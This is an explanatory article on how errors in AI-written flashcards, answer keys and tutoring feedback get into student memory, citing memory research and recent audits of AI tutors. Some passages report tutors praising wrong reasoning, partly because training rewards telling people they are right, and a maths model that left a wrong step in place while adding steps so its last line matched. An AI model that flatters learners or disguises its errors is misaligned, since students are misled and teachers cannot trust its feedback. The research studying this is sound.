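# How errors in AI-generated study materials become entrenched in student memory

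## What an entrenched error is and how it is measured

Many students now study from quizzes, flashcards, summaries and explanations written by a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of this material is wrong, and a student who learns from it can remember the mistake and still give it as an answer weeks later. Psychologists studied how people learn false information, and how hard it is to dislodge, for decades before these tools existed, and most of what we know about the problem comes from their experiments.

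In a hypothetical example, a history student asks a chatbot for flashcards on modern Cambodia, and one card has "Many of the leaders of the Khmer Rouge were educated in ___" on the front and "the Soviet Union" on the back. The correct answer is France. Pol Pot and several other leaders of the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, studied in Paris around 1950. The error is easy to believe because many communists from other countries did study in Moscow. The student goes through the deck on four evenings and has a test the week after.

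Students already make decks like this in large numbers. The education organisation Britebound surveyed 3,000 American teenagers in October and November 2025 for *Teens and the AI Future* (2026). Of those who use AI for school, 39% have it make flashcards or practice questions, 45% have it summarise texts and 51% have it explain difficult concepts. About two thirds of the sample use AI for school, so roughly a quarter of all the teenagers surveyed use it to make flashcards or practice questions. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 61% of British undergraduates had asked an AI assistant to explain concepts while they prepared assessed work.

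The widest figures come from PISA, the tests of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the 2025 round, 46% of students in OECD countries said they use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the results, reports that students use chatbots for this general purpose more than for research, drafting or summarising, and that only 14% never or almost never use them for any of these purposes.

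Some students also have AI mark their work. In a survey of 1,017 American teenagers for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 43% of those who use AI for schoolwork said they check finished answers with it, and 40% said they get its feedback on answers they have written. This can also introduce errors, since a student might abandon the right answer, France, because the chatbot marked it wrong.

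### Seeing, remembering, believing, producing

Saying that the student with the bad card has "learned" that the Khmer Rouge leaders studied in the Soviet Union conflates four things that can occur separately.

The student has certainly seen the error, but people forget a lot of what they see once on a flashcard. She may also remember it well enough to say what was on the back of the card if someone asks. Remembering an error is harmless by itself. For example, a history teacher who collects chatbot blunders can remember dozens of them without believing any.

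Believing the error is a further step. The student takes the sentence for a fact about Cambodia and would mark it "true" in a quiz. She might do so without remembering the card, or even without being able to recall "the Soviet Union" unaided, because people tend to judge a statement truer when they have met it before (psychologists call this the illusory truth effect). She may also produce the error by writing "the Soviet Union" in a blank on a test. A student who does that usually believes it, but not always. If she is short of time, she may write down the first country that comes to mind without much confidence in it, especially if the test has no penalty for wrong answers.

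The distinction matters when judging evidence. Counting the mistakes in a thousand AI flashcards measures what students might see, and asking a class at the end of a lesson whether the chatbot got anything wrong measures whether students noticed mistakes. Neither measures what students will write in a later exam.

### Counting what stays

An error is *entrenched* when learners who met it still give it or believe it on a delayed test, days or weeks after the learning, and do so more often than learners who never met it. The delay matters because students may repeat a mistake they saw ten minutes ago but forget it within days. Researchers also need the comparison, since students would make some of the same mistakes without the flashcard. For example, a student who knows only that the Khmer Rouge were communists could reasonably guess "the Soviet Union" without having seen it on a card.

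In the usual experiment, some students see a false answer about a given fact and others see nothing about it. In a careful design the facts rotate, so that each student sees false answers for some facts and acts as the comparison for the rest. After a delay, everyone takes the same final test, often in the form of cued recall, in which students see the question and have to come up with the answer themselves.

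An *intrusion* is a false answer that a student saw earlier in the experiment and later gives. Some students who never saw that answer will also give it, and the rate at which they do is the *baseline rate*. Subtracting the baseline rate from the intrusion rate gives the increase caused by the study material.

In a hypothetical experiment on the Khmer Rouge card, 400 students form four groups of 100. Two groups study the deck with the wrong card in it, and two study the same deck without that card. One group of each kind takes the test after ten minutes, and the other after a week.

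| When the test comes | Wrote "the Soviet Union" after studying the wrong card | Wrote it without having seen the card (baseline rate) | Rise above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes later | 58 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 49 points |
| One week later | 27 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 18 points |

Entrenchment is 18 points, because about nine of the 27 students who got it wrong after a week would probably have given the same wrong answer without the card. Testing only after ten minutes would have given a figure of 49 points, nearly two thirds of which faded within the week.

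Nobody can say which nine, though, because researchers measure the rise above the baseline rate across a group. A teacher looking at one student's exam paper can't tell whether a wrong answer came from remembering the card or from an unlucky guess.

The design of the final test affects how its results should be interpreted. In *The positive and negative consequences of multiple-choice testing*, Roediger and Marsh (2005) warned students not to guess, which makes an intrusion better evidence of belief than it would be on a test that doesn't discourage guessing. The evidence is still indirect, and to measure belief itself, researchers have to ask students how sure they are or have them rate statements as true or false. The later test also has to be as hard as the earlier one for their scores to be comparable. Johal's (2026) undergraduate thesis, *Investigating How AI-Generated Summaries and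 Podcasts Influence Knowledge Retention and Comprehension*, found slightly higher scores about four hours after students had studied summaries than immediately afterwards, but some of the later questions seem to have been easier.

### Practice, and forgetting where a fact came from

The invented experiment uses different students at ten minutes and at one week because a test changes the memory it measures. Recalling an answer makes it easier to recall next time. Psychologists call this the *testing effect*, and it's a large part of why flashcards work. Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007), in *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing*, concluded that students who have taken a multiple-choice test do better on later tests than students who haven't. The gain held for simple definitions, SAT II questions (from American college-admission exams in school subjects) and questions that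 test higher-level concepts.

Recalling an answer does not show whether it is true. On the second evening, the student reads the question, recalls "the Soviet Union", turns the card over and finds the same wrong answer. She is following standard study advice, and if the card had been correct, the same four evenings would have taught her the right answer, France.

*Source memory* is memory for where a fact came from, as opposed to the fact itself. People often remember a fact but forget its source. Most adults who know the capital of Australia couldn't say who told them. This normally doesn't matter, but it becomes a problem when a source turns out to be unreliable. Suppose the student hears in May that the chatbot's history decks were full of mistakes. To act on the warning, she has to recall which of her beliefs about Cambodia came from the deck and which came from her textbook or her teacher.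 If she can't, she will either keep her mistaken belief about the Soviet Union or start doubting things that were right.

### Where the evidence comes from

The research closest to the flashcard is about wrong options on tests. A multiple-choice question shows the student several false answers, called *lures*, and psychologists have worried since the 1920s that students would learn some of them. The *negative suggestion effect* is the rise in intrusions above the baseline rate that comes from seeing false options or statements on a test. Roediger and Butler, in the glossary to a review of retrieval practice, describe it as a student selecting a wrong answer, believing it and so learning an error from the test.

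In their 2005 experiment, Roediger and Marsh gave students a multiple-choice test and later a cued-recall test of general knowledge. Taking the first test improved recall a lot overall. But the more lures (wrong options) students had read, the less the first test helped and the more often they gave lures as answers, despite the warning against guessing. Roediger and Marsh wrote that such tests may create "false knowledge". A multiple-choice question normally includes the true answer among the lures, whereas the invented flashcard has only the false one. The flashcard might therefore do more damage, but this is a guess from the design, not a result.

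Other researchers begin with mistakes that learners make on their own. A student answers a question incorrectly and receives feedback, and the researcher tests her again later to see whether the wrong answer has come back. The main practical lesson, according to Roediger and Butler, is that telling people only whether they were right or wrong doesn't help much, while *correct-answer feedback*, which states the right answer, usually brings solid gains. Surprisingly, people who receive feedback correct the errors they were sure of more often than the errors they weren't sure of, which is known as the *hypercorrection effect*. This suggests that a student who is convinced about the Soviet Union may be more likely to correct her error, provided that somebody tells her the right answer.

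In this work the experimenter knows the answer and writes the feedback, which ensures that the feedback is correct. An AI tutor, meaning a system built on a language model that answers questions, sets practice or gives feedback, may give a student *false feedback*, which presents a wrong answer or explanation as right. The usual design leaves that case out.

Much of the research on what happens after a correction concerns news and public misinformation. In a typical experiment, people read a story about an event such as a fire, and a later message withdraws one detail, such as the cause. When they then answer questions that require reasoning about the event, people often still use the withdrawn detail, and some do so even though they remember the correction. This is the *continued influence effect*. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence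 of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that correction does not, on average, entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The remaining effect was small (a correlation of −0.05, where zero would mean no remaining effect) and only just distinguishable from chance. Results varied a lot, though, and corrections worked less well when people had encountered the falsehood several times beforehand, as students do when they repeatedly review a flashcard that contains an error.

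Almost all of this evidence predates AI tutors, usually by years, since chatbots reached the public only in late 2022. Researchers wrote the lures, feedback and corrections themselves, without AI. The few experiments in which researchers deliberately set up AI tutors to make mistakes date from 2025 and 2026.

How well the older findings carry over to AI errors is partly a matter of judgement. A student's memory for the words "the Soviet Union" on the back of a card probably doesn't depend on who typed them, but whether the student believes them may well. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that AI errors are a distinct form of misinformation because they have no human author or intent to deceive, and suggests that people may believe them because they are fluent and sound authoritative. Shao calls this persuasiveness speculative and says it still needs testing. AI authorship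 could also make errors less believable, since a student who has caught a chatbot making things up may trust its flashcards less than a printed test from school.

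## How errors get into AI-generated study materials and how often

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. The predictions are good enough that most of what current models write about school subjects is true. But the basic process doesn't check sentences against the facts, and sometimes the most likely text is false. People call a fluent false statement of this kind a *hallucination*. Many chatbots can now search the web or run a calculation before they answer, which prevents some of these errors.

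The same process makes the errors believable. Texts about communist leaders often mention study in Moscow, so "the Soviet Union" is a likely ending for the sentence on the Khmer Rouge flashcard and a likely guess for a student.

Errors reach students in several forms. A summary or flashcard may contain a false statement, a quiz may have a wrong answer key, and a worked solution may include a wrong step. Feedback may reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Researchers mostly measure these errors separately, and a model that rarely makes one kind can often make another.

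### False statements

The best recent figure for explanations comes from *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which found incorrect content in 10.1% of 900 conversations that people, mostly students, had with 35 chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026. College teachers had set up the chatbots for their own courses or colleagues, and most ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers exported the data. The errors appeared even though 32 of the 35 chatbots had reference files attached, such as a syllabus or textbook.

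That rate is per conversation, and the rate per statement must be much lower. Another AI model did most of the labelling, so the figure also depends on how well that model spots errors. The researchers first checked its labels against their own on 45 conversations.

Error rates also depend on how people set up a chatbot. Liu and colleagues recruited 200 college students to use ten of the chatbots. Half of the students used the original versions, and half used versions with extra instructions, which included basing claims on available evidence and checking their reasoning. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations with the original chatbots and 2.1% with the modified ones. The extra instructions targeted six faults at once, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the advice about checking. But the rate fell about fivefold with the teachers' own instructions unchanged, so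 it's hard to give a single error rate for a model.

### Wrong answer keys

When a student asks for a quiz, the model usually writes the questions and the answer key together, so the key is only as accurate as the model's own solutions. A wrong key marks the right answer as incorrect and confirms the mistake of a student who chose the false answer listed in the key.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how often AI-generated study materials contain errors. The study, run in the summer of 2026, involved 2,383 people and used questions like those in the GRE, an admission exam for American graduate schools. Some participants spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, which wrote practice problems and answer keys on the spot. Students could press a button to dispute a key they thought was wrong. The dispute rate was highest for GPT-5.4 mini, a small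 OpenAI model, at about 11% of the quantitative problems students attempted.

Nobody checked whether the students' disputes were correct. Some students probably disputed correct answer keys and others accepted wrong ones, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. But a comparison by expert tutors suggests that some disputes probably did catch real errors. The experts judged the AI tutors' practice problems partly on the accuracy of their answer keys, and the AI tutors they preferred also tended to get fewer quantitative disputes.

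Students with AI tutors improved about as much as students with human tutors, and more than students with no tutor. So students can do well on average even if the answer key is occasionally wrong. But the researchers tested these students straight after the session, and the average gain doesn't show what students remembered about the few facts they had practised with wrong answers.

### Wrong steps in worked solutions

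An often-reported figure for AI errors in maths teaching, 32%, comes from *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024). Pardos and Bhandari asked ChatGPT to solve 75 algebra and statistics problems so that students could use the solutions as hints. On average, reviewers rejected 24 of the 75 solutions because both the steps and the answer were wrong. The rate ranged from 25% in elementary algebra to 47% in intermediate algebra. These figures are out of date, because the study used the version of ChatGPT from December 2022, a few weeks after its release.

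Pardos and Bhandari also tried to reduce errors by having ChatGPT solve each problem ten times and keeping the most common final answer. This technique, called *self-consistency*, works when a model's incorrect attempts give many different answers while its correct attempts agree. The error rate fell to 0% in elementary algebra and 2% in intermediate and college algebra, but only to 13% in statistics, presumably because the remaining mistakes were ones ChatGPT made most of the time, which voting can't fix. The learners in the study saw only hints that had passed the check, so their gains (17 percentage points, against 12 with human-written hints) don't show that students can learn safely when some hints contain errors.

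Later models did much better on final answers. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) gave 110 college algebra problems to several OpenAI models, and GPT-4o solved 107. They then posed as students and asked five models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, for tutoring on 30 problems each. The final answer was right in 88.6% of these 150 conversations, but only 56.6% were entirely free of errors. GPT-4o did best, with about 75% of its conversations free of errors.

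All five models are now old, but the gap between the two measures still matters because many tests of AI in maths score only the final answer. A student reads the whole solution and is supposed to learn from its steps.

An AI-generated solution can contain a wrong step and still end with the correct answer. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave models a student's faulty solution together with the correct one and asked them to repair the student's work. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in maths, often left the student's mistake in place and added contradictory steps later so that the last line matched the correct answer. In one example, the model got the disputed step right when it solved the problem by itself. A student who checks her answer against the last line of such a solution finds that it matches, and has no reason to doubt the wrong step.

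### Right answers marked wrong

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) reports an audit of AI feedback on real students' work. In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a 38-question mock statistics exam and got individual feedback from GPT-4, which had the instructors' solutions and scoring guidelines. The researchers read all 2,389 pieces of feedback and found at least one error in 167 of them, or 7%. They defined errors broadly, to include anything that might mislead or confuse a first-term student.

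In some of these errors, GPT-4 rejected correct answers. One question asked students to interpret a regression coefficient of 0.3021 relating holiday spending to household income. Ten students correctly wrote that each additional euro of income goes with €0.3021 more spent on holidays. GPT-4 marked them wrong and gave the correct figure as 30 cents, probably because the instructors' solution also had "30 cents". Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem in algebra, where models rejected a step because the student had written √4 instead of 2. In MindShift's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math*, the journalist Jill Barshay describes typing the same correct answer three times before Khanmigo, the chatbot of the education site Khan Academy, accepted it.

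In these cases, the model seems to compare an answer with the expected one and treat a difference in wording or notation as a mistake. Students can also differ from the expected solution in more than wording or notation, by taking a valid but longer route. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, tested this in propositional logic, where a student derives a conclusion from premises by fixed rules. Logic suited the test because a computer can list every valid step from any point in a proof, which let the researchers sort each step into one of three groups: the best next step, a valid step that brings the student no closer to the conclusion, and an invalid step.

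They took 516 half-finished proofs from a real university course and had seven models play the student and propose a next step. Each model then gave feedback on its own proposals under three conditions, with more or less of the expert's solution in view, which made 10,836 pieces of feedback. All the models were nearly perfect at recognising the best step. On the rest they were poor:

| Model | Rejected a valid but roundabout step | Accepted an invalid step |
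|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55% | 28% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |

The models that rarely rejected sound reasoning missed most of the mistakes. Llama caught nearly all the mistakes but also rejected nearly everything that departed from the expert's solution, though its figures rest on fewer than 50 cases. So the models differed mainly in how strict they were, and none was good at telling a different but sound approach from an error. Showing them more of the expert's solution made almost no difference.

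This benchmark used simulated students and models that are now at least one generation old, so its percentages probably don't apply to AI tutors in late 2026. The trade-off is likely to last longer, because a marker who is unsure must still lean toward accepting or rejecting an answer.

### Wrong answers marked right

In one example from the logic benchmark, the simulated student started from "if not B, then not N", derived "if B, then not N", and called this the contrapositive. The correct contrapositive is "if N, then B", and the student's version doesn't follow from the original statement. The feedback praised the student for recognising the contrapositive.

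One likely cause is that companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like being told they are right. Another is that finding someone else's mistake is a different skill from solving the problem. Srivatsa and colleagues gave models from 2024 the correct solution to a problem and asked them to find the first wrong step in a student's solution. The best models succeeded 64% of the time on school-level problems and 50% on harder ones. A model's ability to solve a problem only weakly predicted whether it could find the student's error.

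Newer models usually notice a student's mistake but are less reliable at locating it. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) scored how DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tutored students who had made a mistake. According to the automated scorer, the models recognized that there was a mistake in 91.5% to 100% of cases but located it in only 72.5% to 78%. A student who learns that her answer is wrong but not where the mistake is may "correct" a step that was fine.

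The hardest errors to catch are those in the reasoning behind a right answer. Suppose a student works out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3, and that the answer must be −3 because both numbers are negative. The answer is correct, so a tutor that checks only the answer will confirm the student's rule. But the rule is false, because it also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3.

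Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied 20,964 real answers, each with a short explanation, from the maths platform Eedi. Expert raters found 343 cases (1.6%) in which a right answer came with flawed reasoning. Two small models that the researchers trained for the task recognised wrong answers almost perfectly but missed over 40% of the misconceptions behind right ones. Exploratory analysis suggested that the models relied too much on the answer and too little on the explanation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, identified 84% of the 61 right answers with flawed reasoning in a test set.

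In a batch of 1,000 answers, about 16 would hide a misconception. Gemini 3 Flash would catch about 13 of them, but would also flag nearly 60 students whose reasoning was sound. In a follow-up in *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) let the models choose "needs clarification" when an explanation was too short to judge. Gemini 3 Flash then detected 70.5% of the hidden misconceptions and marked another 18% as needing clarification. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller Google model, detected 84%, with about eight false alarms for each real detection. Imran and Bulathwela suggest that a tutor should respond to a flag with another question, such as (−5) − (−8), which is little trouble for a student who understands the topic.

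### Why an average can mislead

In the Munich exam, 7% of the feedback was faulty, and the errors were spread unevenly across the questions. Thirteen of the 38 questions produced no faulty comments, while two produced at least 30 each.

One of the two questions asked for quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. The exam had just introduced a new table, but GPT-4 kept using the old one, so almost half of the feedback on that question was wrong. The other question used a variable coded 1 if a household has children and 0 if it doesn't, which GPT-4 repeatedly treated as the number of children. These two mistakes account for 64 of the 167 faulty comments. An instructor who saw only the average would not know that nearly half the class had received false feedback about quartiles.

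Faulty feedback also went more often to the students who most needed a good explanation. In the audit, about 11% of comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of comments on right answers.

The Eedi data show the same clustering. There, 71% of the hidden misconceptions came from two kinds of question, subtraction with negative numbers and equivalent fractions, because the numbers in those questions happened to let a false method give the right answer. A teacher can often prevent this by choosing different numbers.

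It's hard to predict which subjects are risky for a given model. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors on physics, chemistry and maths questions designed to provoke bad teaching, so its error rates don't describe normal use. GPT-5-mini gave misleading or fabricated content in response to 4% of the relevant single questions in physics, 7% in chemistry and 12% in maths. For ten older models with freely available weights, the rates ran from 14% to 93%, and all ten did worse in physics than in maths. A school that switched models could therefore find its list of topics to watch out of date.

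### Comparison with teachers and textbooks

Teachers and textbooks make mistakes too, but none of these audits measured a human error rate on the same work, which makes the figures above harder to interpret. Herklotz and colleagues deliberately left out a human comparison because, in a course of about 300 students, the alternative to AI feedback was no individual feedback. Pardos and Bhandari wrote that 32% was more than one would expect from a teacher, but they gave no error rate for their human tutors, whose hints had already gone through editors.

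*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of how computer science students respond to tutors they perceive as human or as AI, provides a small amount of evidence. Students reported five mistakes by each kind of tutor. One human tutor marked a right answer wrong and quickly took it back, and an AI tutor accepted an answer that had the key condition reversed. Ten reported mistakes are too few to compare error rates, and students can only report the mistakes they notice.

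Older tutoring programs offer a firmer comparison. They follow rules that people wrote for each type of problem, and Gupta and colleagues treat their accuracy on the same algebra problems as 100%. But Pardos and Bhandari estimate that writing and checking such material for one textbook takes a full-time employee up to a year.

### Errors that read well

Some of the faulty feedback in Munich was easy to spot. GPT-4 invented German words, added birds and fish to a table about cats and dogs, and in one case congratulated a student on coordinating with the disability support services. Other errors appeared in clear, confident explanations. For example, several comments described an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order (such as school grades), as nominal, which means its categories have no order (such as eye colour). Herklotz and colleagues expect errors like these to do more lasting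 harm because they "silently" introduce false concepts, but they did not test students later to check.

Their expectation is reasonable given what is known about memory. A student will probably dismiss the comment about disability services as a blunder, but the sentence about ordinal variables looks like the rest of the material, so she is likely to study it with the same care. It also connects with what she already knows about variables, and connected facts are easier to remember than isolated ones.

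For this reason, harm may fall less than the error rate does. As models improved, developers probably got rid of garbled sentences and absurd inventions first, since these are the easiest errors to find and remove. If so, the remaining errors are more convincing on average, and a student who rarely sees an obvious mistake has less reason to check for others.

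## Why learners miss the errors

A false statement on a flashcard or in a chatbot's reply does little harm if the student spots it. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) directly tested how often students do. They built a chatbot for people learning introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic being studied. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help.

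Participants could use an online textbook and a search engine throughout, report problems with a button under each chatbot reply, and earn a small bonus for reports. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, where Li works. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group that encountered none.

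The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that people were not assigned to groups fully at random. Li's team used a statistical method called Bayesian causal inference to estimate how much of the difference the errors caused. A gap of 30 points or more is hard to explain by differences between the groups, but its exact size is less certain than it would be in a randomised trial.

People with little experience of chatbots, and people whose first language wasn't English, were less likely to report errors. Practice scores dropped most among women and among people who knew little statistics beforehand. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered people's *self-efficacy*, their belief that they can manage the subject. This may be because a student who follows bad advice and gets a problem wrong blames herself, since she doesn't know the advice was bad.

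Participants who didn't report an error didn't necessarily believe it. Some may have had doubts but not enough to press the button, and others may have thought the bonus wasn't worth the trouble. The practice scores suggest that such people were a minority, since someone who had privately rejected an answer would have had no reason to use it. But participants had the chatbot beside them while they did the problems, so they could have copied a wrong answer and forgotten it an hour later. All these figures come from the learning session, so they don't show whether any errors became entrenched.

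The 15% figure is also a reason to suspect that error counts based on students' complaints are too low. In *StudentBench*, for example, Northcutt and colleagues counted the answer keys that students disputed. If those students were no better at noticing errors than Li's participants, they missed most of the wrong keys.

### Checking only what looks wrong

When Li's team asked participants how they decided what to check, some said they compared the chatbot's reply with what they already knew and looked it up only if the two conflicted. People read most things this way, but it works badly for beginners. Someone who has just met the idea of a p-value has no prior knowledge that a false statement about it would contradict. Learners who already hold a mistaken idea may even doubt the chatbot when it is right.

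Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially if the topic was new to them. This is usually true for a beginner, which makes the assumption hard to give up. Li thinks that the chatbot's fluent and confident style adds to this trust. Participants who trusted the chatbot less were better at reporting its errors.

Students may miss errors even when they read a chatbot's reasoning as well as its answer. *Beyond Final Answers* and the other audits of worked solutions show that the reasoning can also contain errors, and it can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI's answers were correct and gave them an incentive to judge well. Some people saw only the answers. Others also saw a *reasoning trace*, the working that a model writes out before it answers, or an explanation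 that the model wrote afterwards. Those who saw traces or explanations accepted more of the answers as correct.

The researchers measured the damage with what they call *false trust*, the share of answers a person judges correct that are wrong. In a hypothetical case, a student sees 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Without explanations she accepts 60, including 8 wrong ones, so her false trust is 8/60, or 13%. With explanations she accepts 80, including 15 wrong ones, and her false trust rises to 19%. The explanations helped her accept more right answers, but they didn't help her tell right answers from wrong ones, as she needed them to.

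### False facts in stories

People missed errors in what they read long before chatbots existed. Psychologists have studied this by having people read short stories containing false facts about the real world and then testing their general knowledge.

In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) gave people a general-knowledge test. Two weeks later, they had the same people read stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb (the standard answer is Edison). On a later test, people gave the stories' false answers to questions they had answered correctly before reading, even questions they had answered with the highest confidence. The stories misled people as much about facts they had known as about facts they hadn't.

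The two weeks in this experiment passed before people read the stories, so they show how little existing knowledge protected people, not how long the false facts lasted. People read a sentence in passing, and it later affected what came to mind, without Fazio and colleagues having to convince anyone that Edison was a fraud.

This seems to conflict with the statistics study, where people with less prior knowledge lost more marks. The difference is probably in the tasks, since knowledge can protect a learner only if something makes her use it. Someone reading a story has no reason to consult what she knows about Edison. Someone stuck on a statistics problem has to use what she knows, and if she can work out part of the answer herself, she may notice that the chatbot's version doesn't fit.

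Li suggests that teachers could keep chatbots out of the early part of a course, when students are first trying to understand a concept, and allow them later for tasks such as test preparation. This advice fits her results, but the story experiments suggest that it would only partly solve the problem, because a student who has already learned a fact can still pick up a false version of it while revising.

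### Warnings, easier texts and more time

*Learning errors from fiction* (2006) found that warning students that stories contained errors did not reduce how much they relied on the stories. The students may have been too busy following the text to check it. In a second experiment, the researchers warned everyone and gave some students stories written at a sixth-grade reading level (about age 11 or 12) and others stories at a twelfth-grade level. The easier stories should have left more attention for spotting errors, but the students who read them were just as easily misled.

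*Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge* reports that people who saw stories containing false facts at a slower pace gave more of those false facts on a later general-knowledge test. This surprised the researchers, because slower presentation often reduces false memories of events, apparently by giving people time to check what they remember. The readers seem to have spent the extra time taking in the story, including the errors.

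Making people judge the text as they read did help. When the researchers told readers to mark whether each sentence contained an error, the readers later gave fewer of the false answers. In *Learning errors from fiction*, having readers press a key at each error they detected had a similar effect, though it did not remove the problem. The paper concludes that readers don't monitor a story for truth on their own but can if something keeps reminding them.

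Li's participants also had a button, but they rarely pressed it when the chatbot was wrong. Pressing it was optional, whereas someone who has to mark every sentence must ask each time whether it is true. The story readers were also dealing with general knowledge, and many of them could remember the right answer once they stopped to think. A beginner in statistics may not know whether a sentence is true even when she asks herself.

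It's unclear whether stories make people more or less vulnerable to errors than AI-generated study materials do. Students know that novelists make things up but don't expect it from a tutor, so they might accept a tutor's errors more readily. But a student preparing for an exam may read more critically than someone following a plot.

### Why knowledge goes unused

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though most of them know that it was Noah. Psychologists use this question to show that people can understand a sentence and respond sensibly without comparing its details with what they know. They seem to check only whether a word roughly fits. Moses fits well enough because he is also an old man from the early books of the Bible with a story about a flood of water. Hardly anyone would miss the error if the question named Richard Nixon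 instead.

Franklin seems plausible as the inventor of the light bulb in the same way, because he was an American inventor known for his work on electricity, and "the Soviet Union" seems plausible in a statement about the leaders of the Khmer Rouge. A general feeling that something is off is therefore an unreliable way to catch a language model's errors, which often fit their context.

Repetition makes the problem worse, through the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of trivia statements, some true and some false. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a second list, which mixes some of the old statements with new ones. On average, they rate the old statements as truer, even when those statements are false.

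The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that a sentence is easier to read the second time, and people take that ease as a sign that it is true. This shortcut is often reasonable, because true statements are more likely than false ones to be repeated, but it fails when the repetitions all come from one source. The history student who reads "the Soviet Union" on four evenings still has only one piece of evidence for it. Prior knowledge doesn't fully protect people, since experimenters have found the effect even for statements that contradict facts their participants knew.

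The change in ratings is usually modest, though, and people are judging a statement in front of them. In the story experiments, they had to answer a question, and the false answer came to mind.

### Students who know they are looking for errors

Students can do much better when someone asks them whether a given answer is right. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice physics questions. Each came with an answer and a brief rationale from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that was about a year old by late 2026. Two of the four solutions were wrong. All the students had taken a relevant course or were taking one.

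| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 36 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 34 of 38 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 of 38 |

The engineering students in Deutsch and Oca's study accepted a wrong solution in only 8% of cases but rejected a right one in 21%. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the counts are clear.) Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students do not reliably detect such errors, which seems harsh given these numbers. If anything, the students were too suspicious. That can also lead to errors, because a student who rejects a correct solution may replace it with a mistake of her own.

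Much of the large gap between this result and the 15% in the statistics study comes from the study design. The engineering students had to judge each solution, much like the readers who had to mark every sentence. They already knew some of the physics and had only four short solutions to check. Students revising with a chatbot are rarely in that position. The percentages are also rough, because they come from four questions and 38 volunteers at a single university.

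Deutsch and Oca cite a study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions in which participants missed errors almost 40% of the time. They often preferred the AI's explanations to correct human answers because the AI's were clear and sounded professional.

The evidence is mixed on whether students get better at spotting errors as they use AI more. Among the engineering students, those who used AI more often judged the solutions less accurately (a correlation of −0.36). Those who were more confident that they could spot AI errors also did somewhat worse, but that result could be due to chance. In the statistics study, by contrast, people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. These findings are correlations, and heavy users may differ from light users in other ways, such as how well they know the subject.

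Deutsch and Oca also found that asking the chatbot again, a common way of checking, can fail to reveal an error. Before the survey, they gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 questions from a standard mechanics test, 100 times each. It got three questions wrong every time, and on two of these it chose the same wrong option in all 100 attempts. A student who asked either of those two questions twice would have got the same wrong answer and might have taken the repetition as confirmation. Both wrong solutions in the survey came from questions on which the model mostly repeated one wrong answer.

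### What children look for in a chatbot

Younger learners have had less time to build up knowledge to check answers against, so it matters what else they rely on. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops in which 115 children and teenagers aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. An AI model graded the instructions each child wrote for the chatbot, and if it rated them unclear, vague or inconsistent, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to make it false but just as fluent. The children saw no sign of this and couldn't turn it off. The false replies stopped once the instructions were good enough.

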